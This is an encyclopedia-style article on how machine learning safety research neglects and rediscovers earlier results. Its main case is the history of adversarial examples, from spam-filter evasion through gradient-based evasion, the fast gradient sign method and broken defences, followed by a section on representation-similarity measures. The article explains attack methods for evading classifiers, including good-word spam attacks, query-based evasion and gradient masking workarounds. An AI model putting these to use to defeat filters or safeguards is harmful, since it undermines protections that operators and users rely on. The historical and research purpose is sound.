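# Neglect and independent rediscovery of earlier results in machine learning safety research

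## What counts as neglect or rediscovery, and how machine learning research is published

Machine learning safety research is the study of how machine learning systems fail, how people can misuse them, and how developers can understand and control them. Several of the field's best-known results had earlier versions in neighbouring branches of computer science, in statistics, or in educational testing. A few of these were decades old when safety researchers reached the same results.

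*Independent rediscovery* means finding a result again without having learned it from the earlier work. *Neglect* means that later researchers fail to use or cite an available result that is directly relevant to their work, whether or not they knew of it. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Researchers who keep using a poor method after a better one has been published neglect the better method without rediscovering it. If a finding was never published, a researcher who later repeats it independently has not neglected it, because it was not available.

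### Models, networks and representations

A *model*, in machine learning, is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, so nobody has to write down a rule for telling a cat from a dog, for example. The procedure runs the model on many examples, compares its output with the desired output, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A trained model is the program together with the numbers training produced.

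Most current models are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (one common choice turns every negative sum into zero). The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by *back-propagation*, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards.

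A *representation* is the list of activations that a network computes internally for a given input. A layer with 1,000 units turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers, which define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Researchers study whether two networks arrange the same photographs in the same way, what information the numbers contain, and whether a direction in the space stands for a particular concept.

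A neural network's weights come without labels, which is much of the reason networks are hard to understand. Someone who has every weight can compute the network's answer exactly without knowing why it gives that answer. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation for each decision, so an opaque model can't be used. Research that tries to supply such explanations is called interpretability. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to explain a network's computation fully, potentially as explicitly as an outline of a computer program, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

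### Why a repeat is not by itself a failure

A repeated finding does not always mean that somebody failed to do the reading. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the classic argument for this in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). A "multiple" is a discovery that several people make independently, and a "singleton" is one that only one person makes.

The argument starts from the fairly old observation that once a shared culture has accumulated enough knowledge and tools, and enough competent people are looking at the same problem, somebody will solve it, and quite often several people will. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed some 150 cases of such multiple discovery in 1922. Merton argued that these "multiples" are the normal case, so what needs explaining is a "singleton", a discovery made only once. His boldest statement,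 quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, an apparent singleton is usually a multiple that was cut short when one researcher published and the others saw it and moved on.

Some of the evidence for Merton's theory of multiple discovery comes from cases like Henry Cavendish's. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people then made them again. Scientists also worry about priority as if rivals were close behind them, which John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible of Merton's arguments. The theory's own history also supports it. In a follow-up paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton pointed out that people had been rediscovering the idea for centuries. His partial list of them includes Macaulay, Engels and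 Einstein.

The strong form of the argument has two problems. Clancy observes in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples show only that repeats are possible. Nobody compiled them by taking a full population of ideas and counting how many occurred twice, so they can't be used to estimate the rate. Also, if "in principle" allows a discovery that nobody repeated to count as a multiple that somebody cut short, it is hard to see what would refute the claim. But a much weaker version is enough here. Repeats happen to careful people in every science, so a repeat alone does not show carelessness.

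Whether a repeated result counts as neglect also depends on timing. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, separates simultaneous discovery from its "close cousin", repeated discovery. Two people who prove a theorem in the same year have not neglected each other's work, so the question of neglect comes up only when years separate the two results and the later researchers could have looked for the earlier one.

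Even then, the repeat may not be a waste. Merton was writing when funders worried about "wasteful duplication", and he thought the phrase was based on a mistake. When several teams work on a hard problem, the chance that anyone solves it goes up, and a funder who pays for only one team may end up with no solution. A second discovery also helps to confirm the first, although Merton admitted that people have independently arrived at errors as well. Above all, a published result can be, in Merton's words, "lost in the noise of the great information system that constitutes science", so that somebody has to announce it again before it has any effect. Merton did allow that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which any competent person would solve by working on them.

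### Papers that wait for readers

A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that other researchers rarely cite for years and then suddenly cite heavily. Anthony van Raan introduced the term in *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) and called the paper that first draws attention to the forgotten one its "prince".

The most extreme example in van Raan's data shows how much can depend on luck. In 1986 the physicist Larry Romans published a model of supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between types of particle. For ten years nobody cited it, except perhaps Romans. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski, working on string theory, came upon the same phenomenon independently. A colleague then remembered Romans's paper. Van Raan thinks this was probably because Romans had written it at the same institute in Santa Barbara. Polchinski cited the paper, and 64 citations followed within four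 years. If Romans had worked elsewhere, Polchinski might well have published without citing him.

### Four different complaints

People who complain that a field ignores its past tend to conflate several kinds of failure that call for different remedies.

*Missing credit* is the case where the authors know the earlier work and draw on it but don't cite it. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because they cannot see what the authors had in mind. A recent exception appears in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines the AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. For a paper on the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe electrically charged gases, the published summary of the AI system's reasoning cites related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper never cites it. Missing credit is unfair to the earlier authors and makes the idea harder for readers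 to trace, but a citation repairs most of the damage, since nobody has spent months rediscovering a published result.

In a *repeat made in ignorance*, as happened to Polchinski, a later researcher redoes earlier work in good faith, without knowing of it. Adding a citation afterwards restores the credit, but the researcher has already lost the time spent repeating the work and anything they could have learned from the earlier paper about the next step.

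A *known result left unused* is one that people know about but do nothing with, so more searching would not help. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA carries heredity, but for years the finding had little influence on geneticists, many of whom had heard of it. Gunther Stent later argued that it was premature because nobody could yet connect it logically to the rest of what geneticists knew. Mir and Ausloos (2025) recount this explanation in *Forsaking your own*, as part of their survey of work on late recognition. Back-propagation is an example from machine learning. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog remark in *The Missing Interdiscipline* that the chain rule is centuries old, yet the field seems to have taken decades to realise fully what it could do for neural networks.

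The last complaint concerns an *old idea renamed*. A new name does harm even when the person who coined it knew the old one, because later readers who search for the new term find the new literature and get no hint that an older one exists. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes the same problem in software that judges whether a research idea is new. Laboratory scientists may describe a drug's mechanism in biochemical terms while trial reports describe it by its effects on patients, and a system that compares texts can mistake the two for unrelated subjects.

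A single case can be several of these at once. Renaming in one decade produces honest ignorance in the next.

### Four questions to ask of a case

It helps to put the same questions to every claim of neglect:

1. Was the earlier result the same result?
2. Could the later authors have found it?
3. Did they know of it?
4. What did the gap cost, and what did the later work add?

Judging whether two results are the same is harder than it looks. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn held that a discovery requires both an observation and the right concept for the thing observed, a view that *Scientific Discovery* examines. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen but thought it was a kind of purified ordinary air, so whether he discovered it depends on which of the two requirements one cares about. Similarly, an old paper may contain an equation without its later use, or report an effect as a nuisance in one system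 without recognizing that it is general. Historians mockingly use the word "precursoritis" for the habit of reading a modern idea back into any old text that resembles it.

Whether later authors could have found an earlier work depends on where it appeared and what vocabulary it used. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* lists obscure publication and the lack of a theory to make sense of the findings among the reasons papers go unread. A reference list is weak evidence of whether later authors knew about the work, because they may have left it out through bad faith, or because they hadn't heard of it, forgot it, or judged it irrelevant.

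Complaints of neglect often come from whoever wrote the earlier paper, and Merton's examples suggest that almost any scientist might make one. Harvey Cushing wrote that the surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, the same book includes a letter in which Halsted insists that he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by about six years. Such a complaint may be entirely correct, but it needs checking against the papers.

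The study of sleeping beauties is itself a useful test case. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, described the same phenomenon in 1980 and called it "delayed recognition". Van Raan's 2004 paper does not cite him. Garfield had also looked for examples in citation data, but van Raan ran a systematic count over about 20 million articles. Van Raan could probably have found the earlier work, because Garfield was the most famous person in the field, though he published nearly all of his articles on the subject in magazines that he had founded and edited himself. Van Raan's reference list has only three entries, so it doesn't show whether he knew of Garfield's work. Mir and Ausloos found that researchers other than Garfield had cited the 1980 paper only 10 times by the end of 2004, so Garfield lost credit and the subject hardly advanced for a long time. Van Raan's repetition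 of the idea is hard to call a waste, because his paper added measurements and a catchier name, and a whole literature followed it.

### How the field publishes

Machine learning research is published mainly in conference papers, whereas most sciences rely on journal articles. The large conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are held once a year and have fixed submission deadlines. Volunteer reviewers read the papers over the following months, and researchers present the accepted ones at the conference. A team that misses a deadline has to wait for the next conference, so people tend to finish papers in a rush, including the "related work" section, which is supposed to cover earlier literature.

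Research on language processing, a neighbouring field with similar publishing habits, gives a rough idea of how few papers appear in journals. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) counted 139 journal papers in the field's main archive for 2015, against 1,709 conference papers and 983 papers from workshops, the smaller meetings that usually accompany a conference. Journals in the field take 6 to 18 months from submission to publication. The work cited in conference papers is 5.9 years old on average, against 7.2 in journal papers. Part of this difference must come from the journals' delay, because references age while a paper waits to be published. The difference is therefore only weak evidence of "citational amnesia", the paper's term for not citing enough good older work.

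Submissions and accepted papers at machine learning journals and conferences rose more than fourfold between 2011 and 2021, according to figures that Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog cite. No one can read more than a small fraction of these papers.

Many researchers post a paper online before peer review, as a *preprint*, rather than wait for the conference. Other people read it and build on it at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a large survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), came out in a journal in September 2025, but the preprint had been available since January. Its authors work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at nonprofit groups such as Apollo Research, and at universities including Harvard and MIT. That mix is common in safety research, so people with quite different publishing customs and reasons to publish contribute to the same literature.

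Companies also publish research on their own websites, and they often release a new model with a *system card*, a long report on how the model behaved in tests. Safety researchers write on blogs and public forums such as LessWrong, where a result may appear as a post and never become a paper. According to the review of mechanistic interpretability, the most accessible introductions to that field in 2024 were scattered across blog posts and lists. Knowledge can pass through several such sources. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to interpretability jargon, is loosely based on another writer's guide, which follows one of Anthropic's system cards.

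All this is fast and open to anybody, which helps in a field that changes by the month. But no editor requires a blog post to have a reference list, and citation databases cover informal writing badly. Garfield's printed weekly, *Current Contents*, had the same problem. He cited his own 1980 paper about twenty times in later articles, nearly all of them in that magazine. When Mir and Ausloos searched Web of Science and Scopus, the two main citation databases, neither listed any of the *Current Contents* articles as citing the paper, even though Web of Science is descended from the index Garfield founded.

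## Adversarial examples: from spam filters in 2004 to image classifiers in 2013

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The most famous examples are photographs. At the end of 2013, a group of researchers, several of them at Google, changed a set of pictures too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Spam researchers had been studying the same weakness since at least 2004, but much of the later literature treats the 2013 paper as the start of the subject.

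### Cheating a spam filter

A statistical spam filter classifies a message by the words in it. The most popular kind at the time, *naive Bayes*, gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate email. A word that is 2.7 times as common in legitimate email as in spam gets a weight of about −1, while a typical spam word gets a positive weight. The filter adds up the weights of all the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold, taken here to be zero. Such a classifier is *linear*, meaning that each word changes the total by a fixed amount regardless of what else is in the message.

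Linear filters are easy to evade. Suppose a message scores +3, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds three innocent words with weights of −1, −1.2 and −0.9. The score falls to −0.1, and the filter lets the message through with the advertisement intact.

Spammers worked out for themselves how to change messages to get past filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this into a theory by treating spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something and each spam that gets through earns something. The spammer's best move is therefore the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's score below the filter's threshold, as long as those changes cost less than the spam will earn.

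Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer attacking a naive Bayes filter, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for these changes. For each message that looks legitimate, it computes which spam messages an optimal spammer would have turned into that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. Under attack, this filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed without an attack, and blocked no legitimate mail.

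That success depends on the generous assumption that each side knows everything about the other, and it covers only one round. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, with a heavy penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the contest never settled. Words that the spammer overused began to look like spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows everything about the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attack starts with a message that gets through and makes it more like the spam the attacker wants to send. Each step undoes one of the differences between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and is kept only if the filter still lets the message through. Lowd and Meek proved that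 when all changes cost the same, the final message differs from the intended spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Disguising a message typically took 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could use. The attack also required a median of at least 9,000 test messages in every setting.

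One of the two filters used naive Bayes, and the other used *maximum entropy*, a method that chooses weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam in ordinary use, but the attacker needed only 10 to 12 changes to beat it, compared with 23 to 34 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter relied on a few words with very large weights, and an attacker who can experiment will find them. So a classifier can be more accurate than another on normal inputs but easier to fool on purpose, as image researchers also found eight years later.

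In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied spammers who get no feedback. They found that adding random dictionary words backfires, because so much spam already contains them. Common English words work, but usually only in lists of more than 1,000. The best lists used words that are frequent in news reports or other ordinary text but rare in spam. With the right source of text, fewer than 150 such words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could also send test messages needed only 30.

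This work was familiar to the people who made spam filters. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, an article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, was already discussing Lowd and Meek's results in February 2006.

In the same year Barreno, Nelson and colleagues moved from spam to machine learning in general with *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which offered a taxonomy of attacks and a range of defences. Its most basic distinction is between tampering with the data a model learns from, now usually called *poisoning*, and tampering with the inputs to a trained model, called *evasion*. Adding innocent words to a spam message and altering a photograph to fool an image classifier are both evasion. By the end of the decade the field was called adversarial machine learning, as it still is. Huang, Joseph and colleagues described it as an emerging field of study in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a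 paper that grew out of a talk at a 2010 security workshop.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Nearly all of this work concerned linear classifiers, and some people hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli (2017), two early members of the field, describe a case from 2013 in their history of it, *Wild Patterns*. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. One version used a nonlinear *support vector machine*, a classifier that draws a boundary, which can be curved, as far as possible from the nearest examples of each of two classes. The most aggressive attack they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector.

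Battista Biggio and his colleagues at the University of Cagliari read this and wondered what would happen if somebody designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier in the first place. They answered the question later that year, together with Šrndić and Laskov, at a European machine learning conference. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues), states evasion as an optimisation problem:

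find the x′ that minimises g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ D

Here x is the original malicious input and x′ is the altered version. The function g is the classifier's score, and a positive score means "malicious". The distance d measures how much the attacker has changed, and D is the most the attacker can change. In the spam example, d counts the added words and D is three.

Against a linear classifier, the attacker can simply change the inputs with the most helpful weights, up to the limit set by the budget. If the classifier is nonlinear, the most helpful change depends on the current input, so the attacker has to keep checking. The *gradient* of g lists how fast the score rises as each number in the input rises. The attack computes the gradient, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, pulls the input back if the step has exceeded the budget, and repeats. For a neural network,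 this gradient can be computed with the same chain rule that back-propagation applies to the weights.

The paper first shows the attack on a toy problem, altering a handwritten 3 so that a classifier misclassifies it as a 7. The attack could change the image by at most the equivalent of flipping about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. The change is visible, but the altered image does not look much like a 7.

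The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by how often certain keywords occur in the file's structure. Removing a keyword may break a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords. A linear support vector machine nearly always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The nonlinear version also failed, but only after more additions. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the real classifier and instead trained a stand-in on just 100 files and attacked that.

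Small neural networks seemed to resist the attack because their score is almost flat over large regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. This effect turned out to be important later. Biggio and colleagues got round it by adding a second term to the objective, which pulls the altered file towards the known harmless files. With this term, the attack could cross the flat regions and succeed against the networks.

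### Pictures that look unchanged

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to find out what image networks had learned and were not working on security. According to Biggio and Roli, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change how a network classified it. They expected to see the background or the object's shape change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

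Szegedy's version of the problem fixes the wrong label and minimises the size of the change, while Biggio's fixes the size of the change and minimises the score. The two involve the same quantities and differ mostly in whether one wants to learn how small a change can fool the classifier or how badly a change of a given size can fool it. Szegedy's version has the same form as Dalvi's from 2004, in which the spammer looks for the message closest to the original that the filter lets through.

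Random noise reduces accuracy much less than these deliberate changes do. In one comparison on handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, deliberate changes with an average size of 0.063 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%. An altered picture that fooled one network often fooled others as well, including networks with a different design or different training data.

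These figures come from slides that the statistician Cosma Shalizi showed to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and later put online as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. The slides show how the paper looked to well-read people from a neighbouring field. Shalizi asked what adversarial examples would look like for other kinds of classifier, and wrote, "Someone should try this for a support vector machine". Biggio and colleagues had published exactly that a year earlier. David Choi, who was in the audience, wondered whether the effect might be a general feature of very high-dimensional spaces. A month later, researchers at Google published a similar argument.

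### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear, although the usual guess at the time was that their high nonlinearity was the cause. The paper's explanation uses the same sum as the spam example.

A spammer changes a few inputs by a lot, since a word is either in the message or not. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, and an attacker can move each of them by a tiny amount. Suppose that no input may move by more than ε. In a linear model, the attacker does the most damage by moving each input by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. The score then shifts by

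ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. Take ε = 0.01 and weights that are all 0.5 in size. With 100 inputs the score shifts by 0.5, and with 100,000 inputs it shifts by 500, although no single input has moved by more than 0.01. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the pushes would cancel, and the typical shift with 100,000 inputs would be only about 1.6. This would explain why noise is so much less harmful than a deliberate change of the same size. The argument does assume that weights stay about the same size as the number of inputs grows.

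Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that neural networks behave almost like linear models, since their designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. If so, an attacker can compute the gradient of the error once and move each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, without a long search. This *fast gradient sign method* made a network misclassify photographs even when no pixel changed by more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. On handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25 that made the changes visible, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

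The attack worked just as well on a plain linear model. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under attack. Logistic regression is the same kind of model as the maximum entropy spam filter that Lowd and Meek had evaded in 2005.

The linear account also explains why one attack fools several models. Networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and ran them through a shallow linear model. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

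Not everyone accepts the explanation. Many networks are made of pieces, and the output is exactly linear within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed where the pieces begin and end along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and the directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed more of them than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result certainly rules out a network that is strictly linear around each picture, but a rougher version of the assumption may survive, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, in which case the sum above would still be approximately right.

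### Rediscovery, or the same discovery twice?

By 2017 many papers were being published on adversarial examples in deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 in two years. They complained that this research was "re-discovering well-known phenomena" from their own field, and that many of the papers gave the impression that the subject had begun in 2014.

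They have good evidence that it had not. Besides the papers on spam, they cite a 2007 NIPS workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that followed from it, and the AISec workshop series, which held its tenth meeting in 2017. The NIPS workshop seems the strongest evidence, because NIPS (now NeurIPS) was the conference that neural network researchers themselves attended.

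They also cite an older example, fake fingerprints that a Japanese team made from plastic-like materials to fool recognition systems. Their claim is weaker here because nobody computed the fake fingerprints from the classifier's weakness. If deceiving a classifier were enough, a forged signature would count too.

Biggio and Roli wrote some of the neglected work, so their claims need checking against the papers. Their claim that deep learning researchers later reinvented the attack that repeats small gradient steps, bringing the input back within the allowed amount of change each time, is well supported, because the algorithm printed in the 2013 paper does this. They give themselves too much credit when they write that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms, because the classifier in its digit experiment was a linear support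 vector machine. The nonlinear classifiers in that paper were the PDF detectors.

In a fairly conciliatory reply, Goodfellow (2018) described the two findings of 2013 as concurrent in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture at a security workshop. He said that Biggio's group published first, and that his own earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. Biggio and Roli accept that the discoveries were parallel and began from different premises. The two 2013 papers, published only months apart, are therefore a plain case of Merton's multiple discovery rather than of neglect.

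Szegedy and colleagues list 13 references, none of them to the earlier work on spam or evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues, writing a year later, list 19 and cite none of it either, although Biggio's paper had been out for more than a year. The reference lists don't show whether either group knew of the earlier work.

The image-classifier researchers could have found the earlier work, because the vocabulary had hardly changed. The 2004 and 2005 papers were titled *Adversarial Classification* and *Adversarial Learning*, and Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. But the earlier papers had come out at conferences on data mining, email and computer security, and Biggio's group did not post its 2013 paper as a preprint until August 2017, so anyone who mainly followed preprints could easily have missed it.

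Goodfellow also suggests that his community had taken no interest because, before about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that a deliberately provoked one was unremarkable. Spam filters had become accurate enough much earlier for provoked mistakes to stand out, and spammers were actually trying to evade them.

Szegedy's paper added a great deal by showing for the first time that a change too small to see could defeat the best image classifiers in the world. Anyone can read the extra words in a spammer's email, and the altered 3 in Biggio's experiment is visibly altered. The invisible changes raised a scientific question that spam had not, about whether the networks perceive anything like what people do.

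Credit for discovering transfer between models is harder to assign. Goodfellow gives it to Szegedy, while Biggio and Roli claim it for their own paper. Biggio's group had shown that an attack built against a substitute model also works on the target when both models use the same learning method but different training data. Szegedy's group showed that attacks also transfer between networks with different architectures. Lowd and Meek's word lists were roughly similar, since they came from public text and worked on filters the attacker had never tested.

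The gap did hinder later work. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues still wrote that the cause of adversarial examples had been a mystery, and they had to remind readers that linear models suffer from them too, which anyone who had read the spam papers would have taken as a starting point. They also proposed that RBF networks, which are strongly nonlinear, resist attack because they lose confidence on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Biggio's group had already attacked support vector machines built on the same type of function, and found them harder to evade than linear ones but far from safe. The 2014 paper would have benefited from discussing that result.

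The two fields also spent years with different ideas of what an adversarial example is. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the change must be as small as possible, since a real attacker will make the largest change allowed to get the classifier to be confidently wrong. By 2018 Goodfellow was saying much the same. He preferred a definition that a spam researcher in 2004 would have accepted, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. His example was a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag.

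### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

The field took much longer to learn that a defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against somebody who knows how it works and designs a new attack for it. Cryptographers have taken this for granted since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The spam researchers started from a similar position. In Dalvi's model, the spammer knows the filter completely, and Biggio's group tested every classifier against both an attacker with perfect knowledge and one who had only a substitute for the classifier.

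The PDF detector of 2013 was evaluated without such a test. Its 0.025% failure rate was measured using an attack suited to linear classifiers. Once the gradient attack was available, Šrndić and Laskov, who had built the detector, used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Deep learning researchers then went through the same experience with images. Goodfellow says in his lecture that the outcome depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but defence becomes extremely difficult if the defender moves first and the attacker can adapt. An early result from Goodfellow and colleagues is easy to read too much into. Training a network on fast gradient sign examples cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that figure covers only one single-step attack.

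Many defences of the following years failed because of *gradient masking*. They stalled gradient-based attacks by removing the useful gradient, but left the boundary between the classes as easy to cross as before. An attacker could build a stand-in model with a usable gradient, attack that, and then use the resulting adversarial examples against the defended model. An attack of this kind defeated one such defence, defensive distillation. Biggio and Roli point out that they had published the idea of using a stand-in model in 2013. Their paper had also described the underlying problem, in neural networks that looked robust only because their scores were flat.

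In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. They replaced the parts that caused this with smooth approximations, averaged over the randomness, and attacked again. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed partially.

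The warning was well known in the field after that. Yet in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-examined 13 more defences from leading conferences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and got past all 13. Most of the papers had included attacks meant to adapt to the defence, but the attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of it. Researchers who knew they should test against adaptive attacks, and tried to, still got it wrong, partly because they had to do their best to break something they hoped would work. It is therefore doubtful that a few more citations of the security literature in 2014 would have saved the field much trouble. In 2025, defences for language models with excellent reported results also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

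For images, the most reliable defence is still a form of training on adversarial examples, and it has improved slowly. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. In 2024 the best published models classified roughly three quarters of the photographs correctly under strong attacks of this kind, while ordinary models get well over 95% right without an attack.

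## Measuring whether two networks represent things alike: one formula found in several fields

Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can still have no units in common if they started from different random weights. Unit 12 may respond to fur in one network and to table edges in the other. If one network is wider, pairing units one-to-one leaves some of its units unmatched. Comparing the networks unit by unit therefore reveals little about whether they represent photographs in the same way.

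Safety researchers study particular models and hope to learn something about others. If someone spends months working out how one language model represents a concept, they will have to start again with the next model unless it represents the concept similarly. Adversarial examples that fool several networks suggest that separately trained networks have something in common, but they don't show how much.

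The usual solution is to compare inputs instead of units. For each network, researchers calculate how similar its activations are for each pair of photographs and put the results in a table with one row and one column per photograph. The two tables are the same size even if the networks have different numbers of units, so comparing them shows whether photographs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. People in several fields arrived at versions of this idea, some with exactly the same formula.

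### One formula with three names

Machine learning researchers mostly use *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed as a way to compare neural networks. Let X hold the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y hold the second network's activations for the same inputs. After shifting every column so that its average is zero, the linear version of CKA is

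CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX pairs one unit from each network and is large, positive or negative, when their activations vary together. The score runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a network with two units has activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs, and a second network with one unit has activations (1, 1, −1, −1). YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 16. XᵀX has two entries of 4 and two of 0, so its size is √32, and YᵀY is 4. The score is 16 / (√32 × 4) ≈ 0.71. The second network separates the inputs in one of the two ways the first does. Rotating the first network's activations, so that each unit becomes a mixture of the old two, would leave the score unchanged, which is why the two networks' units don't need to correspond.

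The statistician Yves Escoufier had defined the *RV coefficient* in the early 1970s, and he and Paul Robert developed it in a well-known paper of 1976. They wrote it as

RV = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr((XXᵀ)²) × tr((YYᵀ)²))

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. XXᵀ is the table of similarities between inputs described above. This looks like a different quantity, but tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) always equals ‖YᵀX‖², and tr((XXᵀ)²) always equals ‖XᵀX‖², so RV and linear CKA are the same number. Food scientists use it to check whether products that taste alike are also chemically alike, according to Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, a review of such coefficients.

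Kornblith and colleagues also list CKA as equivalent to the congruence coefficient that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker introduced in 1951. Tucker used the same formula, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, but he used it to decide whether two factor analyses had found the same factor. CKA applies it to all the entries of the two similarity tables.

### From leukaemia to neural networks

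Statisticians began comparing tables of distances in the 1960s as a way to detect epidemics. They wanted to know whether cases of diseases such as leukaemia that occur close together in space also occur close together in time. Nathan Mantel's 1967 version correlates the two sets of distances, then repeatedly shuffles one of them to see how large a correlation would arise by chance. Josse and Holmes counted about 7,000 papers that cite Mantel, more than half of them in ecology and genetics, but only 370 that cite Escoufier's original papers on RV. They complain of "rediscoveries" and of a lack of connection between the literatures.

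Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied the same idea to neural networks in 2000, in a philosophy journal. They wanted to answer the objection that two networks with different units could not be said to have the same thoughts. They trained small networks on one classification task, varying the number of units and the encoding of the inputs, and correlated the distances between activations across networks. They found that the networks had similar representations.

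Neuroscientists had the same difficulty comparing brains, since no neuron in a monkey has a known counterpart in a person. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). In its common form, researchers measure how dissimilar the activity is for each pair of images in each of two brains or models. They then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities, which is Mantel's coefficient with ranks in place of the raw values.

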